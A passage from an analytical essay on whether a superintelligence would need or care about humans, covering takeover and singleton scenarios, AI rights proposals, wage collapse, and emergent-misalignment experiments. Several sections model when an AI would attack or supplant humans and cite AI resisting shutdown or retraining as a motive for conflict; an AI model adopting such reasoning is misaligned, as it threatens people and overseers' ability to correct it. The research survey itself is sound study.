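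Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project could overtake the rest of the world combined. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains seem fairly similar in design, yet only humans built cities, so a team that found a few deep insights might gain a comparable advantage. Its machine would then use that advantage to find more insights. He also doubted that rivals could easily copy improvements from a machine built on a different design.

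Hanson thought that intelligence depends mostly on a great stock of knowledge and many modest tools, more than any one team could produce. He expected projects that traded and copied improvements to outgrow projects that kept to themselves. Farming and industry made the world economy grow far faster, and the societies that adopted them early did well, but no single farm or factory took over the world.

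Since then, Hanson has proved right that AI systems would need an enormous amount of human knowledge. Yudkowsky's emphasis on general methods also looks sound, because models learned most of that knowledge through one kind of training instead of having people enter it by hand. Neither point settles who would win a race between self-improving machines.

The size of the lead depends largely on how fast improvements leak compared with how fast new ones arrive. If the second project in the example could copy everything within a month, the first would be 2.3 times ahead after 55 months instead of 24. The leader would also have to turn its better software into control over factories, chips and armies, and the trailing projects could combine against it.

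### Merging into one

Rivals might also form a single agent by agreement. Take the two machines that want the world's iron, one for paperclips and the other for bridges. If they fight, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the war will destroy 30 per cent of the iron. By fighting, the first machine can expect 42 per cent of the original iron and the second 28 per cent. Both would get more by splitting the iron 60 to 40 without a war.

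They could make the deal last by building a joint successor and handing everything over to it. Its utility function might be

0.6 × log(iron used for paperclips) + 0.4 × log(iron used for bridges)

which is highest when 60 per cent of the iron goes to paperclips and 40 per cent to bridges. The world would then have one agent with one utility function, though neither of the original machines had that goal. I. J. Good imagined something like this when he expected American and Russian machines to confer and merge.

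Such a deal depends on trust. Two programs could perhaps inspect each other's code, which human negotiators cannot do with each other's brains. Palladium's essay argues that this won't work because results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, limit what any formal system can prove about itself. It adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, spent years looking for provably stable designs and gave up.

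The essay then extends the argument to singletons in general and concludes that none is possible. A dominant system would have to divide its work among parts, such as data centres on opposite coasts, and each part would develop its own interests. With no outside enemy to unite them, the parts would start to compete. The system's values would also go out of date as it changed the world they were made for.

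That conclusion is too strong. Gödel's theorems limit what can be proved, but a bank can rely on its branches without a proof that they will never rebel. One institute's failure to find a provably stable design is weak evidence that nobody could build a reliable one. A singleton also doesn't need to be perfectly united, since governments still collect taxes and guard borders when their ministries disagree. But the essay identifies a real difficulty. Copies of a program start with the same goal and then learn different things, so a system that spread across the world would have to keep its copies in agreement for as long as it lasted. This is much like the problem of keeping a goal intact in a successor.

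### A plural explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, think the picture of one enormous mind is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

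Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. People already direct groups of AI agents, and an agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. The researchers imagine billions of humans working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city". They worry that policies designed to stop a single giant mind would target something that may never exist.

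The major transitions in evolution, which they cite, give their conclusion some support, but less than they think, because several of those transitions turned groups into individuals. Single cells that once lived separately became parts of animals, and most of them lost the ability to reproduce alone. The body they form acts as a unit, for example when it runs from danger. An intelligence explosion could therefore start with many agents and still end in something that acts as one. Human institutions have so far stopped well short of that, perhaps because people cannot copy themselves or share memories directly. Software can already copy itself, and may come to share memories directly.

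### Debates inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also look for plurality inside individual models. They cite their own work with Junsol Kim and others on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning often reads like a conversation in which one voice proposes an answer, another objects and a third checks the calculation. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought". When the researchers strengthened the conversational pattern, the models did better on hard problems, which suggests that the pattern contributes to their accuracy. Models also become more conversational when developers reward them only for correct answers.

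This is good evidence about how the models reason, but much weaker evidence that they have several goals. A barrister preparing for trial may argue the other side's case well without wanting that side to win. Similarly, the voices in a model's reasoning may all serve one goal, which is to find the right answer. The finding about training points towards this reading, since a reward for accuracy alone would encourage debate only if debate made the answers more accurate.

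Multiple goals would produce different evidence. If one voice favored a safe plan and another a fast one, they should keep disagreeing after accepting the same facts, and the losing voice might reappear in later, unrelated tasks. Researchers could also strengthen one voice and see whether the model started to choose different outcomes, rather than just reaching the same outcome more or less often. Without such results, a society of thought is compatible with a single final goal, just as people in a company can disagree about how to make more money while sharing that goal.

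### Outcomes that nobody aims at

Even if the future contains many systems with many goals, it could still move in one direction. A puzzle about traffic shows how. Every morning 4,000 cars drive from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The cars divide equally, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone arrives in 65 minutes.

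The council then builds a very short link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Because a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one takes 45, each car's route planner sends its driver along both narrow roads. Each narrow road now carries all 4,000 cars, and the journey takes 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because switching to either wide road would make the trip 85 minutes. Every planner correctly picks the fastest route for its own driver, and none has the goal of making journeys longer, but together they have added 15 minutes to everyone's trip.

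AI systems could reach worse results in the same way. Each developer might prefer a slower race but speed up because the others will, and each military might prefer to keep people in charge of its weapons but fear an enemy that reacts faster. Making each system more intelligent or obedient would not help, because the problem is how their choices combine.

Competition can also change which goals are common without any system changing its own goals. Suppose half the world's resources belong to systems that reinvest everything and double their holdings each year. The other half belongs to systems that spend part of their income on things they value and grow by 80 per cent a year. The first group holds about 74 per cent of all resources after ten years and 96 per cent after thirty. By then, growth might appear to be the goal of the whole economy, although no ruler had imposed it.

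Evans and colleagues want to handle such problems with institutions. They compare AI agents to the people in a courtroom, where the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles and the system works whoever fills them. They suggest, for example, that a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while other AI systems checked the government's. This is a sensible answer to the traffic puzzle, because the council has authority over every driver and could close the new road. But rival states and companies have no such authority above them. They could agree on rules and watch one another, as countries do under arms treaties. If they instead created an authority that could enforce the rules on all of them, they would have built a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though no single mind was in control.

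## Would a superintelligence need anything from humans?

People would be safer if AI systems needed them for something, whether one system ends up in charge or billions share the world. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might keep people alive because they helped it make paperclips. Such a reason may hold while AI depends on human workers but disappear once robots can replace them, so each one needs to be tested for both periods. Whether a system might care about people for their own sake is a separate question.

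### While the machines still depend on people

AI systems depend on people to make their chips, repair their buildings and generate their electricity. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that a superintelligence would therefore be foolish to start a war, because fighting would disrupt its supply of chips and power and risk its existence for things it could get peacefully. She proposes giving AI systems legal rights to continued existence and to the computers they run on. In return, they would help make people richer.

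Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work. Her argument is strong until then, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. A system that depends on the power grid needs grid engineers, who number far fewer than eight billion, and they don't have to be free. A system that expects to manage without people in five years also has a reason to be helpful until then, since cooperation may be the quickest way to get the robots built. Its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards.

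### Trading with a better worker

Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to think that people could stay useful even to a machine that was better than them at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates it with a lawyer and an accountant. Alice, the lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, the accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

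Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, apply the same reasoning to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose the AI can find 1,000 primes in an hour of computing time, and would need that same hour to steer a robot through a server repair. A human technician would need all day to do the repair. If the AI trades the technician something it can produce in ten minutes, such as a vaccine formula, it gives up about 170 primes instead of 1,000.

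Salib and Goldstein argue that trade like this could become more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, because its time would be worth more. That is true only if it improves faster at finding primes than at repairing servers. If it gets a thousand times faster at both, a repair still takes it as long as finding 1,000 primes.

An AI can also copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. If it is short of chips, hiring people frees some chips for finding primes, and people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use what it needs whenever they eat or heat their homes. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take all the power and let humans "starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips.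 But making chips takes energy, minerals and land. A system that could turn farmland into solar panels and chip factories would again compete with people for the resources they need to live.

### A wage below the cost of living

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side will gain enough to live on. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day to a machine, which pays a wage of 0.5 and so gains 0.5 a day from the trade. Suppose also that the land that feeds the person could yield 5 a day if the machine used it for something else. The machine would be 4.5 a day better off taking the land, even after losing the person's work, so the trade gives it no reason to leave the person the land.

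In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the textbook calculation assumes both workers go on existing whatever happens. His counterexamples are horses after the arrival of cars, and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land was. According to *More than programming?* (2023), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, then fell to about three million by 1960. Horses are an imperfect guide to what would happen to people, because they owned no property and had no votes, but their decline does show that a long record of finding new work can end within a lifetime.

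Economic models differ on how far wages would fall. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) describes an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo has also suggested, according to Fortune (2026), that much of today's work may never be automated because computing power will have more important uses. In that case people would still have work, but it would be left to them because it mattered so little to growth.

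*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. Society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. But those jobs depend on demand from other people, and a machine indifferent to humans would have no use for them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that people can still earn income from work even close to full automation if machines make the remaining human work productive enough or capital grows fast enough. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites him for a chance of roughly 33 per cent that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and 67 per cent within a century.

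People can also live on what they own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off because of income from investments. (Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation.) In the land example, an owner could rent the land to the machine for up to 5 a day and stop working. After full automation, people's safety would therefore depend less on their skills than on what they owned and whether the machines respected their property. People who own nothing would need others to share with them.

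### Is seizure more expensive than trade?

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make trade the better choice for both humans and AI systems. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner may shut it down or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to resist, and each side has a reason to strike first. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can.

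They support this with a simple game. If one side attacks and the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts add the option of a small, repeatable trade that gives each side 3 each time. After 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000, so both do better by trading than by attacking.

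The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how long the trading lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But it can reverse the result. Suppose that after each trade there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI will stop needing anything people sell. On average the trading is then worth 3,000 to the AI, which is less than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. Trading would be worth more than attacking only if the chance were below six in ten thousand. So the prospect that the AI will stop needing people can undermine cooperation long before that happens.

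Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace is only one of two stable outcomes in this game. The other is conflict, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would show that people intended to cooperate.

Some historical evidence supports Salib and Goldstein. They cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict, and research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In most such cases, though, neither group could easily replace the other. They also mention that the Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it gained more by taking their money than by leaving them to do business, even though this damaged the country's trade.

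The losses from fighting can be a reason for peace even without trade, as they were for the two machines competing for the world's iron. Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to people and AI, assuming that each side is equally likely to win and that war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent of the resources from fighting, so it would leave people at most about 2 per cent in a peaceful deal. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither trade nor the losses from war would give an arbitrarily powerful AI a reason for restraint. They suggest keeping those losses high, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI tried to take over.

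Other machines might help to enforce the law. Sekatskaya expects many superintelligences with different designs, which would need legal protection from one another and would share an interest in stopping any that tried to seize control. This could work, but the machines might honour contracts among themselves and exclude people, much as European settlers respected one another's property while taking land from Native Americans.

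### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to the common reassurance that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit, giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would still need a reason to give it away.

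*On Eating the Sun* explains why a system that wanted more computing power would want the Sun. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the most computing an object could do is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. Nobody knows how to build anything on this scale. But a superintelligence still confined to Earth would give up a larger share of its resources by sparing people, because the planet's land, minerals and sunlight would be most of what it could reach.

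Yudkowsky is right that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it, but a very weak reason could be enough to justify a small one. Suppose a system already controls everything in the solar system except Earth's sunlight, and attacking Earth would carry some risk of losing everything, perhaps because people had hidden weapons or another machine took their side. The sunlight is worth the attack only if that risk is below one in 2.2 billion.

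Leaving people alone may also be risky for a superintelligence. People who had built one could build another, with different goals and a use for the same resources. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of such a rival taking everything, the expected loss would be about 2,200 times the value of Earth's sunlight. The risk of a rival could therefore give a system a much stronger motive to act against humanity than the resources it would gain by doing so.

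A superintelligence that wanted to stop people from building rivals wouldn't necessarily kill them. It could instead control the factories that make advanced chips, or watch every large data centre. Other machines might also be a greater threat to it, since they would be better than people at designing competitors. Its choice would depend on whether supervising people permanently would take more resources or carry more risk than attacking them once. Under supervision people might live comfortably, but they would have lost control of their future.

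### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Optimists point out that stronger species seldom try to exterminate weaker ones. People protect bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore most plankton. Destroying an opponent tends to get harder as the survivors hide or fight back, which is one reason rival criminal gangs often divide territory instead of fighting to the end. Greater intelligence would make killing easier, but it would make cooperation and avoidance easier too. People might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them, and a superintelligence would be able to explain jobs to people.

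These comparisons support the optimists less than they appear to. People protect bees because they have no cheap substitute for pollination, so bees resemble humans only while AI still depends on people. Horses are the better comparison for the period after that. Avoiding another species is easy only when the two sides don't need the same thing. A swimmer can avoid jellyfish by moving along the beach, but a farmer who wants to plant crops where a rainforest stands can't leave the forest's animals in place.

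People ignore plankton partly because there is little they can do with the open ocean. A more intelligent species can find uses for more places and materials. Nobody had much reason to dig up uranium before physicists learned how to split its atoms. Greater ability may therefore change the balance between harmless and harmful outcomes.

Counting peaceful relationships is also a poor way to estimate the risk. The count includes thousands of species that have never competed with people for anything, and leaves out those that people have already driven extinct. The comparisons show that conflict between unequal species isn't inevitable, but not how likely it would be with a superintelligence.

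### People as a source of information

A superintelligence might keep people because it could learn from them. Sekatskaya points out that ours is the only known civilisation, and argues that a digital copy would be simpler than the original, unreliable and resource-intensive. A machine that wanted to predict how alien societies behave, for example, might find living people very useful. It could not bring people back once they were gone, so it would have a reason to keep them while it was unsure what it might want to know.

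*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people are unlikely to be an AI's best source of fascination or historical value. An AI that valued interesting minds could use the same matter to build minds it found more interesting. One that valued history could preserve brains or store a digital record of the arrangement of people's atoms. The essay adds that if an AI did find people the most fascinating thing in the universe, the result would probably be horrible for them.

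Even if a machine needed living people, it wouldn't need many. A pollster has to ask roughly 10,000 randomly chosen people to estimate, within about one percentage point, what share of a population prefers tea to coffee. That number is almost the same whether the population is one million or eight billion. To study natural behaviour, the machine might have to leave its subjects free, just as a biologist studying wild wolves can't cage them. But one protected region might be enough for that, and experiments would be easier to run on captives.

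Information is therefore a better reason to keep some people than to keep everyone, and this reason weakens as the machine's records improve. Sekatskaya's doubts about copying matter most early on, when simulations are crude and a mistake could destroy the only original.

### Hidden inspectors and distant buyers

A superintelligence might have a reason to treat humans well if it suspected that its world was a simulation, built to find out how it treats weaker beings. It would be like a chef who has a reason to cook well for everyone because any diner might be an inspector for a restaurant guide. The superintelligence might also have a reason to spare humans if it expected to meet a distant civilisation that would offer it something in return for humanity's survival, or would refuse to deal with a machine that had killed its makers.

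Sparing people would use so few of a superintelligence's resources that a small chance of a reward might be reason enough to do it. Suppose the system estimates a one-in-a-million chance that sparing people will increase its resources by 1 per cent. The expected gain is then about 22 times what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

The main objection is that this argument requires beings who want humans in particular to survive and would reward the machine for sparing them with something it values, such as paperclips. Simulators might care about countless other things. Some might reward the machine for preserving beetles, and others for killing people. A system that spent resources on every remote possibility would soon run out, so it would have to estimate which possibilities were more likely.

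Defenders can answer that these possibilities are not all equally likely. A civilisation that had nearly lost control of its own AI might sympathise with others in the same position, while few would have any reason to reward a machine for killing its makers. This is a sensible guess, but about beings nobody has observed. If the chance of a reward were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the expected gain would be only about a fiftieth of what the machine would give up to earn it. Nobody can estimate such chances accurately enough to know whether the expected gain would exceed the loss.

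Distant buyers might also accept less than a living planet. If Anyone Builds It describes a machine that stores records of humanity, meets aliens with a superintelligence of their own, and sells them a copy. The aliens might then run digital humans in a kind of zoo. Still, unlike the value of human labour, the prospect of trade with aliens would remain a reason for restraint after robots took over the work. That reason could even grow stronger as the machine spread through space and became more likely to meet other civilisations.

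### The harm an indifferent system can do

If people have so little to offer, a superintelligence might ignore them, but it could still harm them. Farmers who clear rainforest usually have nothing against the frogs that live there. A superintelligence could cover farmland with solar panels or shade the Earth with collectors in space. The waste heat from enough computers would warm the planet whatever they were calculating.

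A superintelligence that ignores humans is safe for them only if it uses very little, or uses only things that people don't need. Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems will stay within those limits. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its developer would call it a failure and build another. This argument is persuasive as long as developers compete to sell capable systems.

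MIRI also argues in its essay that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to serve it, since this would achieve its modest goals too. That would make building an ambitious AI one acceptable choice for the lazy AI, but doing nothing might be another. As with other successors, the lazy AI would also have to consider whether the new machine would serve it.

Indifferent machines could do great harm through voluntary contracts, without attacking anyone or breaking any law. Suppose machines offer to rent a tenant farmer's land for five times what the farmer earns. The landlord accepts, and the tenant loses the land that provided their food. If the same thing happens everywhere, food becomes too expensive for anyone who has only their labour to sell. The tenant then goes hungry unless somebody taxes the landlord, taxes the machines or gives food away.

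## Would a superintelligence care about humans for their own sake?

A superintelligence that had no use for people might still protect them because it cared about them. It could come to care by discovering a moral truth, or it could have learned to care during training.

Relying on a superintelligence to discover morality for itself depends on the convergence thesis, which has little evidence behind it, and a true morality might not favour humans anyway. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer accepts that a superintelligence would probably be better than us at working out what is right, but asks what we would do if the right thing were to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards. Anyone who wants people to survive in that case needs the system to care about people in particular, which is more likely to come from training than from discovery.

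### A millionth of the Sun

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he doesn't think complete indifference is the main reason to expect those deaths. Humans give a little weight to the wishes of creatures that have no power over them, and he thinks we would devote well over a millionth of our resources to such creatures. Humans evolved this kindness without anyone trying to produce it, whereas AI systems learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano therefore sees no basis for confidence that they would be a million times less kind than we are.

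A tiny share of the Sun's output could be plenty for humans. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. One part in a million of that is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, based on the figure in the MIRI essay on sunlight. Divided among eight billion people, it would give each person nearly 50 gigawatts, as much as dozens of large power stations produce. Even one part in a trillion would give each person nearly 50 kilowatts, some twenty times what the average person uses now. But that share would be too small to keep Earth lit, which takes about one part in 2.2 billion, so people would have to live somewhere much smaller.

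However, a tiny share would be enough for humans only if the total were large. A millionth of Earth's land is about 150 square kilometres, which is less than Liechtenstein. A system that had not yet left the planet would need to care far more than that, or be willing to wait. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay a superintelligence's expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A system racing against a rival might not have a month to spare. A comment in the online discussion *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia where existing humans* lists such conflict among the ways people could die even if AI systems cared about them slightly. The systems might also fail to coordinate on sparing people, or have other preferences that outweighed their kindness.

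### A small weight is not always a small share

Whether people would benefit from a system's slight concern for them depends on the form that concern takes. Suppose the system leaves humans a share h of all resources and wants the rest for paperclips.

| What the system maximises | What it leaves to humans |
|---|---|
| 0.999999 × log(1 − h) + 0.000001 × log(h) | One part in a million |
| 0.999999 × (1 − h) + 0.000001 × h | Nothing |
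| (1 − h), plus 0.000001 if humans survive | Just enough for survival, if that takes less than one part in a million |

All three systems give humans a weight of about one in a million. The first values each additional paperclip less as it makes more. The second leaves humans nothing because each unit of resources is worth more to it as paperclips, however many it already has. The third can achieve its goal completely with few resources. Christiano's argument works for systems like the first and third. People often give to charity in a similar way, since those who would never give away half their income will still pay a small amount to prevent an extinction.

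Christiano also argues that a mind with many separate values has many chances to include a kind one. If a system had 300 independent values, each with a 1 per cent chance of including some concern for weaker beings, the chance that at least one did would be 95 per cent. But values that come from the same training are not independent. If they all depended on one feature of that training, the overall chance could stay close to 1 per cent.

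Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. For example, our ancestors lived among relatives and allies, traded favours they could not track exactly, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano answers that nothing on the list looks unusually favourable to kindness, and that AI systems have their own list, which includes imitating kind people. But he accepts that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. Training would eventually remove a system's kindness if being kind lowered its score often enough.

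Humans are only one example, which is too few to say how common kindness is among intelligent minds. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that a superintelligence would not care about humans for their own sake at all.

### Caring in the wrong way

Soares and Yudkowsky accept that a superintelligence might have some preference about humans, but they doubt that this preference would be for people to get what they want. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, compares such a system to a human conservationist. Someone who loves nature might still, given the power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people to suit its other preferences.

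Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could be satisfied in many different ways. A system could grant every wish, including someone's wish for the human race to end. It could enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these cases as illustrations, not forecasts.

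More complicated values would not solve the problem by themselves. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the same website, includes a story by Soares about an AI that turns galaxies into puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the AI's values are complicated, but there is no audience and nobody benefits. According to the essay, most possible minds would not value the existence of other kinds of mind. Like other claims about most possible minds, this is weak evidence about the ones developers will build.

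Christiano replies that a helper can ask people what they want. If they plainly object to being killed or remade, he argues, someone with ordinary kindness would try something else or leave them alone. Soares worries that people might agree to every small step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He has also said that the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned superintelligence to keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them.

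The two sides are partly talking about different outcomes, human survival and a good future for humans. The wish to stay alive is among the easiest human wishes to detect, so a crude concern for people might be enough to save them. A good future requires the system to understand and respect much subtler wishes. In a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares says that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it reflects and becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems want what people intend). His claim is more plausible if "care" means giving people a good future than if it means letting them live.

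### Chimpanzees

Intelligence does not by itself make people care about other species. Most people do not devote much to chimpanzees, and brilliant mathematicians don't reliably become conservationists. Optimists sometimes point out that the cleverest species on Earth produced Jane Goodall, who devoted her life to chimpanzees. Her intelligence let her understand them better than anyone before her, but it does not explain why she chose to study them.

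Chimpanzees also show how little protection a small share of resources can buy. People spend far more than a millionth of the world economy (roughly $100 million a year) on protecting wild animals, but chimpanzees are still endangered because they need forests that people want for timber and farmland.

The comparison with chimpanzees is unfair to AI in one respect, because developers choose what to reward and can test the resulting system before releasing it, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over what humans would value.

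### What would ants ask for?

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, supposes that this influence works perfectly. In his thought experiment, ants have somehow made humans serve them, and the humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. He tells it through imaginary memoirs by the humans.

In one memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. Ants have no concept of science, so nobody has told the people to study the world, and the people can only watch when a disease destroys the colonies. In another memoir, people have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They end up breeding anteaters on vast farms and dropping them beside anthills to have more anteaters to kill. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

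Tighter rules prevent the farms but also most of the help. If humans may only give ants information, they can tell them where the food is but cannot explain a fungus to them. If humans may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its nest but cannot develop an antifungal drug. If humans may change anything except the anthill, they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, and the ants never find out whether they would have liked to live on another planet.

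The last memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It studies their behaviour and debates whether they would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the choice would be a very different creature. The council might settle on maximising pleasure minus pain, but that would be a human idea of what is good for ants.

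Unlike ants, people can say that they want to live, ask what a plan will do and learn unfamiliar ideas. With enough help, they could still usefully judge the proposals of a superintelligence that was only somewhat beyond the best human experts. Conitzer considers this possibility but doubts that human understanding is unlimited, and he gives quantum physics as a sign that we may already be near its limit. His argument weakens the hope that people could steer a superintelligence towards the best possible future more than it weakens the hope that they would survive, and some readers may find the galaxy of laboratories acceptable.

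### Narrow training, broad effects

Until a superintelligence exists, the best evidence about acquired values comes from experiments on how current models generalise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o and other models on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the main dataset as 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning about it.

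The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though these subjects had nothing to do with programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues did not find it in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when users in the training examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They suggested that insecure code implies a malicious author only when nobody has asked for it.

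Researchers usually have a second model grade the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, scores each answer out of 100 for coherence and, separately, for alignment with human values. It discards answers below 50 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment.

The rate of misaligned answers can be low. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), reports rates of about 2 to 5 per cent for six versions of a model trained on insecure code, compared with zero for the original model. These estimates are very uncertain, and the ranges for four of the six versions include zero. Versions trained on the educational data did no better, at about 5 to 7 per cent, which counts against the idea that an innocent reason for the code prevents the effect.

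Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced broad misalignment without using code, by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. It also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

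This suggests that training can select a character the model has already learned from text. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions implied by the data or to features of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open because each group has tested its explanation on different models and data.

### Do good values spread too?

If training on a little bad data can make a model take on a malicious persona, a little good data might bring out a decent one in the same way. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). They first trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful, without any safety training, and more than 90 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained it on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half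 good responses to requests of one kind, such as requests to harass someone.

The model also became safer on other subjects, including kinds of request that the researchers had removed from the training data. Even the worst of these narrowly trained models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Models trained on good responses to many kinds of harmful request did better still, so the good behaviour learned from narrow training generalised widely but not completely.

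The models also picked up moral outlooks. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the good responses according to four sets of principles, three based on ethical theories and one on deference to humans. A model trained on responses based on consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right, later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones. The deferential outlook carried over less clearly. The same starting model could therefore acquire different values from different training, as someone who rejects the convergence thesis would expect.

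These results cannot show whether good values spread as easily as bad ones, because the studies measured different things. Del Pinal and colleagues mostly measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, while Betley and colleagues counted malicious responses that nobody had asked for. A model can also refuse a harmful request without caring about the potential victim.

### Do they survive more training?

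Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether this kind of retraining removes the misalignment completely. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code training, the rate rose to 0.41 per cent, which is small but well above the usual rate. GPT-4o without either round of training gave no misaligned answers.

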